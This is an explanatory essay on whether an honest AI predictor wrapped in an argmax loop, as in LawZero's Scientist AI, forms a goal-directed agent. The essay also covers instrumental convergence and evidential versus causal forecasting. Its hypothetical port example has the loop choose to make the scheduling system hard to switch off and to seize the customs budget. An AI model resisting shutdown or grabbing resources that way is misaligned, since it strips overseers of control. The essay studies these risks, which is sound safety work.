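# Is a predictor whose forecasts are maximized over actions a goal-directed agent?

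## The predictor, the maximizing loop and the question in dispute

Some AI safety researchers propose building powerful systems that only predict. Asked what would happen if somebody took a certain action, such a system returns a probability or an expected value. A few lines of ordinary code can query the system about many actions and pick the one with the best forecast. Researchers disagree about whether the predictor and this code together make a goal-directed agent, with the risks they associate with such agents, even though nobody gave the predictor a goal.

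A prominent current proposal for a pure predictor is Scientist AI, from the research organisation LawZero and its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can forecast what agents will do, and what actions will lead to, without being an agent that picks its answers to bring something about. They add that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agentic system, and they leave the safety of such systems outside the paper's scope. The dispute is about that use, and it would remain even if every forecast were accurate. AI forecasters now roughly match professional human ones. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference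 that was not statistically significant.

### The parts and the formula

The predictor takes a question and returns a number. The target is the outcome it forecasts for a given date, such as the number of containers a port clears by the end of next year. The candidate set is the list of actions to compare. A selection rule uses the forecasts to choose an action, and the simplest rule picks the action with the highest forecast. A person who reads the recommendation, or software that issues the orders itself, then carries out the choice. A scaffold is the ordinary code around a model that determines what to ask it and what to do with the answers. In the Scientist AI design described in *AI Safety* (2026), an external scaffold receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates what those actions would lead to.

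In symbols, the choice is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(Y_T) \mid a\,\right]$$

$A$ is the candidate set, and $a$ is one action in it. $Y_T$ is the outcome at date $T$, so $T$ fixes the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast extends. $U$ is a scoring rule that gives better outcomes higher numbers. $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid a\,]$ is the conditional forecast, which is the average score over the possible outcomes given that someone takes action $a$. $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest average score, called $a^*$. The predictor supplies only the conditional forecast, while $A$, $U$, $T$ and the instruction to take the maximum come from outside it.

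The choice of $U$ can change which plan the formula selects. Suppose one plan is certain to clear 3.9 million containers in a year, and another has an even chance of clearing 3.0 or 4.5 million. If $U$ counts containers, the formula selects the certain plan, because 3.9 million is more than the gamble's average of 3.75 million. If $U$ is 1 for any year above 4 million and 0 for any other, the formula compares probabilities of passing 4 million and selects the gamble, because its probability is one half and the certain plan's is zero. The forecasts need not come from an AI. In decision markets, traders forecast the results of rival decisions, and economists who study these markets call the version with probabilities the MAX decision rule. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines the rule as always selecting the action with the highest predicted probability of a desired outcome.

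### Karnofsky's pseudocode

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the loop down in May 2011. He was arguing by email with the programmer Jaan Tallinn over the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group whose work Tallinn defended and Karnofsky doubted. One of his doubts was that a very capable AI might turn out to be a program that reports. In the emails, which carry the names of both Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he first pictured a program of two lines: predict what follows from a hypothetical action, then print the prediction. Five days later he sent a longer version, which he likened to Google Maps. Put into plainer words, it runs:

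```
U = a score built from what the user asks for
for each possible action a:
    outcome = predict(a, data)
    if U(outcome) beats the best score so far:
        keep a and its score
report the action kept
```

Karnofsky fixed both the data and the list of actions in advance. Working out what the user wants would take only human-level understanding, he thought, and the prediction function was the only piece that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn picked the prediction function. (Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* of 2012, counted four components whose workings the sketch left unexplained, among them the search through possible actions.)

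The code follows the formula almost line by line, except when the prediction function returns a single expected outcome. The code then scores that outcome, whereas the formula averages the scores of all possible outcomes. The two agree if the score is simply the number of containers, but not if a plan must reach a pass mark of 4 million. In that case the code scores the gamble zero because its average outcome is 3.75 million, although it has an even chance of success.

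Karnofsky's last line only reports, and Tallinn objected that very little stands between that line and a powerful optimizer. Somebody could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, such as one that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. Tallinn later asked whether Karnofsky agreed that adding such a main loop was rather trivial. "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky answered, because a program able only to send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. He doubted how much the combined system could accomplish, but he did not dispute Tallinn's claim that it would be an optimizer. Karnofsky put more weight on the difference between reporting an action and executing it, which became his dividing line between "tool" and "agent" AI in the 2012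 essay excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

### A port with five options

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a port's scheduling system consists of an accurate predictor and an argmax loop. The loop queries the predictor for three forecasts about each of five actions.

| Action | Containers cleared in one day (thousands) | Containers cleared in one year (thousands) | Probability of serious harm |
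|---|---|---|---|
| a1: keep the schedule | 10.0 | 3,650 | 0.001 |
| a2: reorder the berths | 10.4 | 3,780 | 0.001 |
| a3: extend the night shift | 10.9 | 3,900 | 0.005 |
| a4: take control of the customs budget | 9.8 | 4,300 | 0.03 |
| a5: make the scheduling system hard to replace or switch off | 9.9 | 4,450 | 0.20 |

Neither of the last two actions moves a container by itself, and on the first day both do slightly worse than leaving everything alone. Yet a5 has the highest forecast for the year, because under every other action the port's managers may at some point replace the scheduling system with a slower one. Each of those forecasts is therefore an average over possible years in which the present system keeps running and possible years in which a slower one takes over. Action a5 removes most of the slow years from the average. The predictor doesn't need to prefer that the system survive,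 since any accurate forecaster, human or not, would give the same number even with no interest in the outcome.

The simplest choice leaves those two actions out. Let the target be containers cleared in one day, let $U$ count them, and let the candidate set be a1, a2 and a3. The loop compares the forecasts 10.0, 10.4 and 10.9 and returns a3, the longer night shift. That action is five times as likely as either alternative to end in serious harm (0.005 against 0.001), but this doesn't affect the choice because $U$ counts only containers. If the managers had asked for the lowest probability of harm instead, a1 and a2 would have tied for best, with the same predictor and the same three actions. With the original target, if a crane broke down and the forecast for a3 fell to 10.2, the loop would switch to a2.

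### Goal-directedness, instrumental convergence and power-seeking

People usually call a system goal-directed when it chooses actions because of their outcomes and chooses differently when the goal or the circumstances change, as in those two switches. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) breaks the idea into three conditions: an objective, a model of how actions relate to outcomes, and the capacity to adapt when that model changes. The definition draws on work by Kenton and colleagues, whose test is whether a system would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. A thermostat with fixed temperature thresholds fails this test because it would still switch the boiler on when the rooms got cold, even if the boiler had been rewired to cool the house. The port's loop passes the test, as the example of the broken crane shows.

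Goal-directedness in this sense does not imply consciousness or desire. It fits the usual picture of an agent in economics, in which an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In the port, the predictor supplies the beliefs and the loop chooses the action. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this view alongside another from theoretical neuroscience, which treats an agent as an active predictor that minimizes a single quantity, free energy, both when it updates a belief and when it chooses an action. Anyone who holds the second view will probably find the division between predictor and loop less natural.

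Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few means, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, serve most goals. For example, a system with almost any goal can do more to achieve it if it isn't switched off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of the proposed means (self-preservation, resources, information, better cognition) can be classed as power. Power-seeking is choosing actions that keep or increase control over later outcomes. In the port example, a4 is an attempt to gain resources and a5 is an attempt to stay in operation.

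Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, warns that the best-known statement of the thesis, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, combines two claims that need separate support: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Arguments for catastrophe need the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

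The port's one-year column supports only the claim about usefulness. Making the system hard to switch off would help the container count, but whether the system does so depends on the loop and on whether a5 is in the candidate set. Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank is that he has other values, but if $U$ counts only containers, no other value enters the loop's choice. So the step from "useful" to "pursued" looks shorter for a bare argmax loop than for a person. The step from "pursued" to catastrophe is no shorter, since a scheduling system that port managers cannot easily replace is a problem for only one port. Several authors have tried to prove general theorems about how many goals favour power, but Thorstad disputes that these establish any more.

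### Three questions that people run together

Bengio and colleagues say the predictor is not an agent, because their training method never rewards it for the effects of its answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that an oracle, a system that answers questions, is an agent as soon as it interacts with a persistent world, though its actions consist only of text and its influence is narrower. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, grants that a question-answering oracle can be viewed as an agent that acts on its surroundings indirectly. The dispute is partly about whether answering counts as acting, but the consequential question is whether anything, in training or in use, selects the answers for their effects.

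There is much less disagreement about whether the combined system is an agent. Tarsney counts a system as an artificial agent, very roughly, if it has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. He thinks present-day language models are not particularly agentic on their own but can form part of larger systems that are. In such a system, a user supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and adjusts to the results. Bengio and colleagues likewise place any agency the system needs in the scaffold. By the functional definition, the port's system is an agent even if all it does is choose to extend a night shift, provided that something acts on that choice.

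Whether the combined system is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is goal-directed. The port's system, with a one-day target and three ordinary actions, is goal-directed, but the worst it can do is overwork the night crew. A system can also be dangerous without being an agent, at least if Karnofsky was right about his own program. He insisted that it would only report, but agreed that it would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about somebody connecting it to a program with a goal of its own.

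## What is claimed for a predictor on its own, and whether it covers the loop

Plans to get useful work out of a pure predictor are older than Scientist AI. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argued that a large language model can be thought of as a predictor that observes the world through "cameras", their word for the process that collected its training text. They had in mind a myopic predictor, which always gives the best prediction available, even if a worse one would make later predictions easier. In their view, such a model would have no reason to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. They thought careful questioning of such models was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of them.

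Hubinger and colleagues did not think this made an argmax loop safe. Suppose a planner always picks the action with the best forecast for the number of happy people. Following an earlier report by Paul Christiano and others, they warned that the planner could easily pick an action after which people only look happy on the cameras. The forecast would still be accurate, because the cameras would show happy people. Planning directly with a predictor would probably require some access to what the predictor has inferred about the world behind the cameras, so they looked for other uses, such as predicting what human researchers would write about AI safety.

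### How Scientist AI keeps goals out of the predictor

Bengio and colleagues worry that either of two training steps could give a language model goals that nobody chose. The model first learns by imitating people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward it for answers that people approve of. The Scientist AI design changes the target of training, the data, and the signals that training may use.

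The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves given some starting beliefs and a body of evidence. In symbols, the predictor's answer $Q(y \mid x)$ should match

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context, and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records. The prior $P_0$ spreads belief broadly over possible causal explanations of the world and favours short ones. The training loss is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every query. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because the prior and the data alone determine its answers, regardless of the effects of those answers. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are sparse.

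Before training, software sorts every record into facts and communication acts. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something at a certain time and place. Suppose a crane supplier's brochure promises a port 10 per cent more throughput. The dataset then holds the fact that the brochure made the promise, while the truth of the promise stays an open question to which the predictor must assign a probability. If the prior gives the promise an even chance of being true, and suppliers print such promises 90 per cent of the time when they are true and 60 per cent of the time when they are false, the posterior is

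$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

A model that had learned to imitate text would repeat a brochure's promise, and it would also imitate text in which people express goals or plead for their lives. The predictor has to explain why somebody wrote the text, and training does not reward it for writing more text like it.

Clean data would not be enough if training rewarded forecasts for what they bring about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, forecasts that Brazil will lose, and throws the match. LawZero's safeguard is consequence-invariant training, which means that the loss and the rules for updating the predictor and choosing which saved version to keep must not reward or penalize it for anything its answers cause. Even keeping the version that proved most accurate after release would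 violate this requirement, because a version can become accurate by making the world easier to predict. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, by answering hypothetical questions about what would happen if it released a particular number.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a counter that moves one step left or right along a line at random. The released forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is correct once released, so a perfectly accurate predictor could still steer the counter. The formal version of consequence-invariance therefore adds a symmetry condition that if left and right are swapped throughout the future, the predictor's answers must be swapped too. A predictor with this symmetry cannot pull the counter toward position 5 from both sides, because it would have to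 pull just as hard toward position −5. It could still pull the counter toward zero, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that gap. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because an unfinished predictor will nearly always make asymmetric errors.

The predictor is also stateless. Its answer depends only on the current query, and it has no memory between queries, so it cannot carry a plan from one query to the next.

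### The bound on dangerous predictors

A real training run stops short of the perfect posterior, and it might stop at a predictor with a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues limit the probability of this with a theorem:

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers raises the odds of some named harm by more than a set amount, compared with releasing nothing. A guardrail first withholds any answer with too high a forecast of harm. All possible predictors are sorted into bands by their training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the predictor is still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.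 With invented values of $10^{-12}$ for $R_{\text{shell}}$ and 1,000 for $C_{\text{bad}}$, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

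The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to pass a harmful reply as safe at 100 critical moments with each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Red teams could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one narrow band, but finding none would not confirm it.

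The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ rests on consequence-invariance. If no training signal indicates which predictors are dangerous, training can favour them only through some accidental correlation. An online post, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, suggests that the correlation might not be accidental, because reasoning that picks steps for their results is more general than a set of rules of thumb, so the model that best fits the data may well contain it. One commenter replied that developers make predictors by fitting past observations and extrapolating, and do not start with an advanced agent trapped in a box. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden optimizer would have to keep giving falsely low estimates of harm, which would raise the loss. This answer is strong when the loss is near zero, because any predictor with such a low loss must give almost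 the same answers as the posterior, however it works internally. At higher loss, the answer depends on the unproved claim that dangerous patterns are rare.

The argument also assumes that the prior allows the true causal model of the world, that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer events, and that the honest posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail throughout deployment. The theorem does not cover mistakes from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, interacting predictors, or agentic scaffolds built on top of a predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes agentic extensions as a direction of current research.

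### An accurate predictor inside an argmax loop

The theorem excludes agentic scaffolds, so it does not cover an argmax loop. Its reasoning might still apply to one, which makes the premises worth checking separately.

The bound is about predictors that deviate from the posterior. In the port example, the forecasts were accurate, and making the scheduling system hard to switch off (action a5) still scored highest over one year. If those forecasts match the posterior, a predictor with zero loss would also forecast 4.45 million containers for a5, and the loop would select the same action. Reducing the probability of a dangerous predictor to zero would therefore not change the choice. For a perfect predictor, the safety of the system depends on the premise that the honest posterior's answers add little risk behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that somebody has to check or assume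 this for each kind of harm and each deployment. Connecting the answers to a maximizer is a new deployment, so a check made without the maximizer doesn't cover it.

Consequence-invariance restricts how the predictor is trained. The argmax runs after training and chooses actions only by their forecast consequences. Bengio and colleagues use this distinction to argue that their own guardrail, which deliberately responds to forecast harm, doesn't conflict with consequence-invariance, because the guardrail belongs to the scaffold and applies an explicit outside criterion. By the same reasoning, an argmax doesn't conflict with it, so a port could run a maximizer on a perfectly consequence-invariant predictor.

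The predictor's statelessness doesn't carry over to the combined system. Karnofsky's pseudocode already keeps the best action so far and its score, and a scaffold could also store a plan, yesterday's results and the next question to ask. Sorting facts from claims does carry over, but it doesn't stop the loop from choosing a5. It keeps human drives such as self-preservation out of the predictor, and the loop chooses a5 for its container count, which doesn't depend on those drives.

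### LawZero's three pillars of agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a non-technical account of the same design and treats agency as a matter of degree that rests on three pillars. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, all else being equal. By this standard, an ordinary classifier has no preference, but one that artificially puts double weight on one class does. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. LawZero is trying to build a system with high intelligence, few affordances and very little goal-directedness, because it holds that removing any one pillar substantially reduces the risk.

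The port's predictor fits that description, since it contains a lot of information about ports and can only return a number. The scoring rule $U$ adds a preference between outcomes by ranking more containers above fewer. The staff or software that carry out the chosen action provide the affordances. The combined system therefore has all three pillars, even though the predictor is unchanged.

Fornasiere and colleagues concede that developers can easily give a language model goal-directedness "through deployment scaffolding". The goal-directedness they describe comes from imitation. When the context sets up a goal, the model continues the text as a goal-directed person would. Sorting facts from claims may well prevent this. An argmax loop doesn't depend on imitation, because it only compares forecasts and picks the action with the highest one.

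### Go and the 664 bits

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk, used the board game Go to explain why agentic predictors should be rare. Suppose that about one move in 100 is good at each turn, and that a player has to find the good one about 100 times to beat a reasonable opponent. The chance of doing so at random is

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{100} = 10^{-200}, \qquad \log_2\left(10^{200}\right) \approx 664 \text{ bits}$$

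Bengio proposes scoring agency by the number of bits a system has to get right to reach its goal in spite of chance and opponents. A bit is the information needed to halve a set of possibilities, so picking one move out of 100 takes about 6.64 bits, and making 100 such choices takes about 664. The share of predictors that would bias their answers to reach a goal shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so training that pulls a predictor toward the posterior is very unlikely to produce such a predictor by accident.

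A loop could use an accurate predictor to play Go. Before each move, it would query the predictor for the probability of winning after each of 100 possible moves, assuming that the same loop will choose the later moves. It would then play the move with the highest forecast. Each choice would supply 6.64 bits, so after 100 moves the loop would have made 10,000 queries and supplied all 664 bits. A player with no forecasts, trying whole sequences of moves at random, would need about $10^{200}$ attempts on average to find a winning one.

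The argmax loop can find a win because the forecasts show at every turn which move is closest to one. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about training when they write that reliably finding a rare outcome "requires optimization guided by a signal of proximity". They withhold that signal when training the predictor, but an accurate forecast of the target provides it to the loop. So the rarity argument can be right about training and still give no protection when the predictor is used in the loop. If one plan in a million would make the port's scheduling system impossible to replace, a manager who drew plans at random would almost never propose it, but a loop that compared all million would return it whenever it had the highest forecast.

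### The parts of the claim that survive

Much of what LawZero claims for the predictor still holds inside the loop. The forecasts stay honest, which matters most for the probability of serious harm, a column in the port's table that the loop doesn't use. The predictor gives a5 a probability of 0.20. A predictor with a stake in a5 might have reported 0.001, and the managers would have had no warning.

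The predictor also has no aim that conflicts with a new instruction, so if the managers change $U$, nothing in the predictor steers the loop back toward containers. The managers' goal is written in a few lines of code that anyone can read. That is an advantage over an agent that acquired its goals during training, because that agent's developers may not know what its goals are.

Knowing the goal does not tell a reader what the loop will do to reach it, though. Nothing in a line that counts containers cleared in a year indicates a5, so the reader has to look at the forecasts or at the action the loop returns.

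These advantages last only while the loop's choices stay out of training. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes an oracle with a similar split between a predicting network and a search that selects the report. According to the paper, engineers can grade the network on accuracy alone as long as no gradient, the signal that adjusts its weights, runs back through the search's choice. A port could break the separation without any gradients if its managers tested several versions of the predictor and kept the one whose year ended with the most containers. They would then be selecting predictors for their consequences, which consequence-invariant training forbids. They could safely add the year's records to later training data, as long as they treated those records like any other observations.

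### Governance and auditable code

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on LawZero's work, argues that the case for a goal-free predictor holds only while nobody adds a scaffold. The absence of a scaffold is "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact", and no theorem about training can show that nobody will add one. The commentary presents this as a statement of what the programme still needs, not as a refutation. The point is hard to dispute, because an argmax loop takes so little code.

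*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the related worry that a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer could return a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. This isn't quite right for a predictor that only returns probabilities, because a person or another system has to propose the steps. But a scaffold that generated plans might well propose building an agent, and that plan might rank first under an accurate forecast.

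LawZero says that agency belongs in explicit, auditable code and never in the predictor's weights. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes. Their examples include how well calibrated an answer is and which of several consistent answers carries the lowest forecast of harm. They leave the requirements for richer kinds of agency to later work. Explicit criteria deal with hidden goals, but they don't rule out the port's loop, whose criterion is fully explicit and which still returns a5. An audit would have to examine what the criterion selects as well as how it is written. *AI Safety* similarly treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls.

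LawZero intends to put a scaffold around the predictor. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. From the answers, he said, "you can actually just produce a policy", meaning a rule that chooses an action in each situation. He also called the predictor a foundation for an agent with its own training and the same kind of guarantees. The published theorem doesn't cover such an agent. Bengio's question also includes a safety goal, while the question in the port's loop is only about containers.

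## What exactly the predictor is asked

The question "How many containers will the port clear, given action a?" can refer to what usually happened when somebody took that action, or to what would happen if the port took it now. Statisticians write the first, evidential forecast as $P(Y \mid a)$ and the second, interventional forecast as $P(Y \mid do(a))$, where "do" means that somebody imposes the action from outside, regardless of the circumstances. Correct answers to the two versions can put the same two actions in opposite orders.

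### A relief crew for emergencies

Suppose the port can work with its regular crew or call in a relief crew. The invented records below cover 100 days, 20 of which had emergencies such as storms.

| | Ordinary days | Emergency days |
|---|---|---|
| Regular crew: days worked | 76 | 4 |
| Regular crew: containers per day (thousands) | 10 | 4 |
| Relief crew: days worked | 4 | 16 |
| Relief crew: containers per day (thousands) | 11 | 6 |

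The relief crew cleared more containers on both kinds of day, but managers mostly called it in when things had already gone wrong. The evidential forecast averages over the days on which each crew actually worked:

$$\text{regular: } \frac{76 \times 10 + 4 \times 4}{80} = 9.7 \qquad \text{relief: } \frac{4 \times 11 + 16 \times 6}{20} = 7.0$$

The interventional forecast gives ordinary days and emergencies their overall shares of 80 and 20 per cent, because calling in a crew doesn't cause a storm:

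$$\text{regular: } 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8 \qquad \text{relief: } 0.8 \times 11 + 0.2 \times 6 = 10.0$$

A loop that maximizes the evidential forecast keeps the regular crew. A loop that maximizes the interventional forecast calls in the relief crew. With $s$ for the kind of day, the general formulas differ only in the last term:

$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_s P(y \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a) \qquad P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(y \mid s, a)\,P(s)$$

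If the query mentions that a storm is coming, the two forecasts are the same, and the relief crew wins by 6 to 4. The problem comes from facts that influenced the managers but are missing from the query.

More records of the same kind would not help. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states the general result that, without causal assumptions, data from passive observation cannot determine what an intervention would do. Suppose the relief crew, unused to the port's cranes, kept breaking them and so caused the emergencies. The 100 records could be exactly the same, but 7.0 would then be the right forecast for calling the crew in.

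*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models learn $P(Y \mid X)$ from passive text, while a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, is aligned with $P(Y \mid do(X))$ by construction. That seems too generous to world models, because one fitted to the port's records without the weather would also return 7.0 for the relief crew. The paper does add that causal reasoning needs enough data from interventions. Bengio and colleagues use interventional hypothetical questions to forecast the effects of releasing an answer, and a port would need such questions about its crews.

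### Evidential and causal choice

The two loops correspond to two rival theories of rational choice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) writes them as the same argmax over different forecasts. Evidential decision theory maximizes expected utility under $P(y \mid a)$, and causal decision theory maximizes it under $P(y \mid do(a))$.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable forecaster has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. If the forecaster is right 99 per cent of the time, the evidential forecast is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so evidential theory recommends taking one. Causal theory recommends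 taking both, because the opaque box's contents are already fixed and the second box always adds $1,000. Everitt and colleagues also give a case that counts against evidential theory. A parasite makes people fond of cats, so petting a kitten is evidence of infection. An evidential agent therefore refuses to pet it, even though petting doesn't cause infection.

The online post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* considers an argmax loop around a language model trained on sequences of actions, states and rewards, and calls the result an evidential decision theorist. A comment on the post argues that cases like the relief crew show a less interesting mistake. For example, a person who knows that sick people go to the doctor might stay at home, without checking how they feel, in order to have evidence of being healthy. They would be applying a pattern learned from people who check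 their health to somebody who hasn't. Similarly, the port's managers looked at the weather and the loop did not. An evidential reasoner who knew this would drop the link between crew and weather, and would also arrive at 8.8 and 10.0.

The comment is persuasive about the relief crew, which shows a bad forecast more than a bad theory of choice. But Newcomb-like cases remain, and copies of a single AI system could produce them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma. An evidential agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that its copy will too, while a causal agent defects. The paper builds its theory on evidential choice partly because current models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. An argmax loop around such a model is probably evidential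 by default.

The commenter raises another difficulty, which affects any loop that always takes the action with the highest forecast. A loop choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill might start with a forecast of $5 for the five and, wrongly, $0 for the ten. It would then take the five every time and never test the false forecast. The usual remedy is to make some choices at random during training.

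### Treating one's own action as evidence

Researchers first described the next two failures in models that imitate an expert's actions. Both carry over to a loop that compares forecasts.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the records contains a prize. A model trained on those records forecasts a prize with probability 1 for either box, which gives a loop that uses the model no basis for choosing between them. The loop will find the prize only half the time, and an interventional forecast would have given that probability for each box. This is auto-suggestive delusion, in which the model treats its own action as evidence of a fact it never observed.

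Failure doesn't necessarily correct the delusion. *Shaking the foundations* reports a small simulation with five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The best machine pays out on 75 per cent of pulls and the others on 25 per cent. If the model counts its own pull as the expert's, every pull multiplies the odds that this machine is better than any given rival by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third (0.25/0.75), but combined with the factor of 6, it doubles them. In one run, machine 1 was the best, but the model pulled machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, the factor of 6 disappeared, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly pulling machine 1.

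*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that predicts the author of a research paper with low confidence and outputs "Maxwell". That name is now part of the text. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why language models give absurd answers, although they expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text is informative. The commenter on the post about utility-maximising agents wanted more evidence before accepting it as an explanation of hallucination.

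### Underrating one's own later steps

The second failure Douglas and colleagues describe is predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model forecasts the result of a first step as if somebody less capable will choose the later steps.

Suppose the port has a backlog to clear by Tuesday night. On Monday it can leave its cranes as they are, which gives a 1/2 chance of success whatever happens next. Or it can split them into two teams, which is certain to succeed if the port follows the right one of four plans on Tuesday and certain to fail otherwise. Past managers picked Tuesday's plan at random, so the accurate forecast from their records is 1/4 for splitting the cranes and 1/2 for leaving them, and the loop leaves them. But if the loop had split them, it would have compared the four plans on Tuesday and picked the right one, so splitting would have succeeded every time, rather than a quarter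 of the time as it did for past managers.

A language model can also infer from its own mistakes that the text's author is careless. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the history. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from producing likely continuations toward succeeding at the task, or that the history left out their earlier reasoning. The first explanation fits the account by Douglas and colleagues, but the experiment can't separate the two.

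### Retraining on the system's own choices

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes predictor-policy incoherence in the limit. In their idealized procedure, a model acts many times, and the next model imitates only the attempts that succeeded. For the port's cranes, starting with managers who split them half the time, the procedure gives:

| Round | Chance of splitting the cranes | Chance of clearing the backlog |
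|---|---|---|
| Managers' records | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| First model | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Third model | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Fourth model | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first model splits the cranes less often than the managers did, because most of their successes came from leaving the cranes alone. But it has learned to follow a split with the right plan. From then on every split succeeds, and the odds of splitting double each round.

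The proof requires that the starting model give every action a nonzero probability. A bare argmax loop doesn't meet this condition because it never splits the cranes, so it never records what happens after a split. If it tried the split occasionally, it would choose the right plan on Tuesday, and retraining would raise the forecast from 1/4 to 1. The port could also avoid the problem without retraining by including whole two-day plans in the candidate set.

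Retraining fixes auto-suggestive delusion because no hidden fact influences the system's own choices. If the port's loop sometimes chose crews at random, regardless of the weather, the relief crew would get its normal share of ordinary days, and the evidential forecasts in those records would approach 8.8 and 10.0. Ortega and colleagues had proposed a different fix, in which an expert shows the model what the right action would have been after each action the model takes, but this requires an expert who knows the hidden facts.

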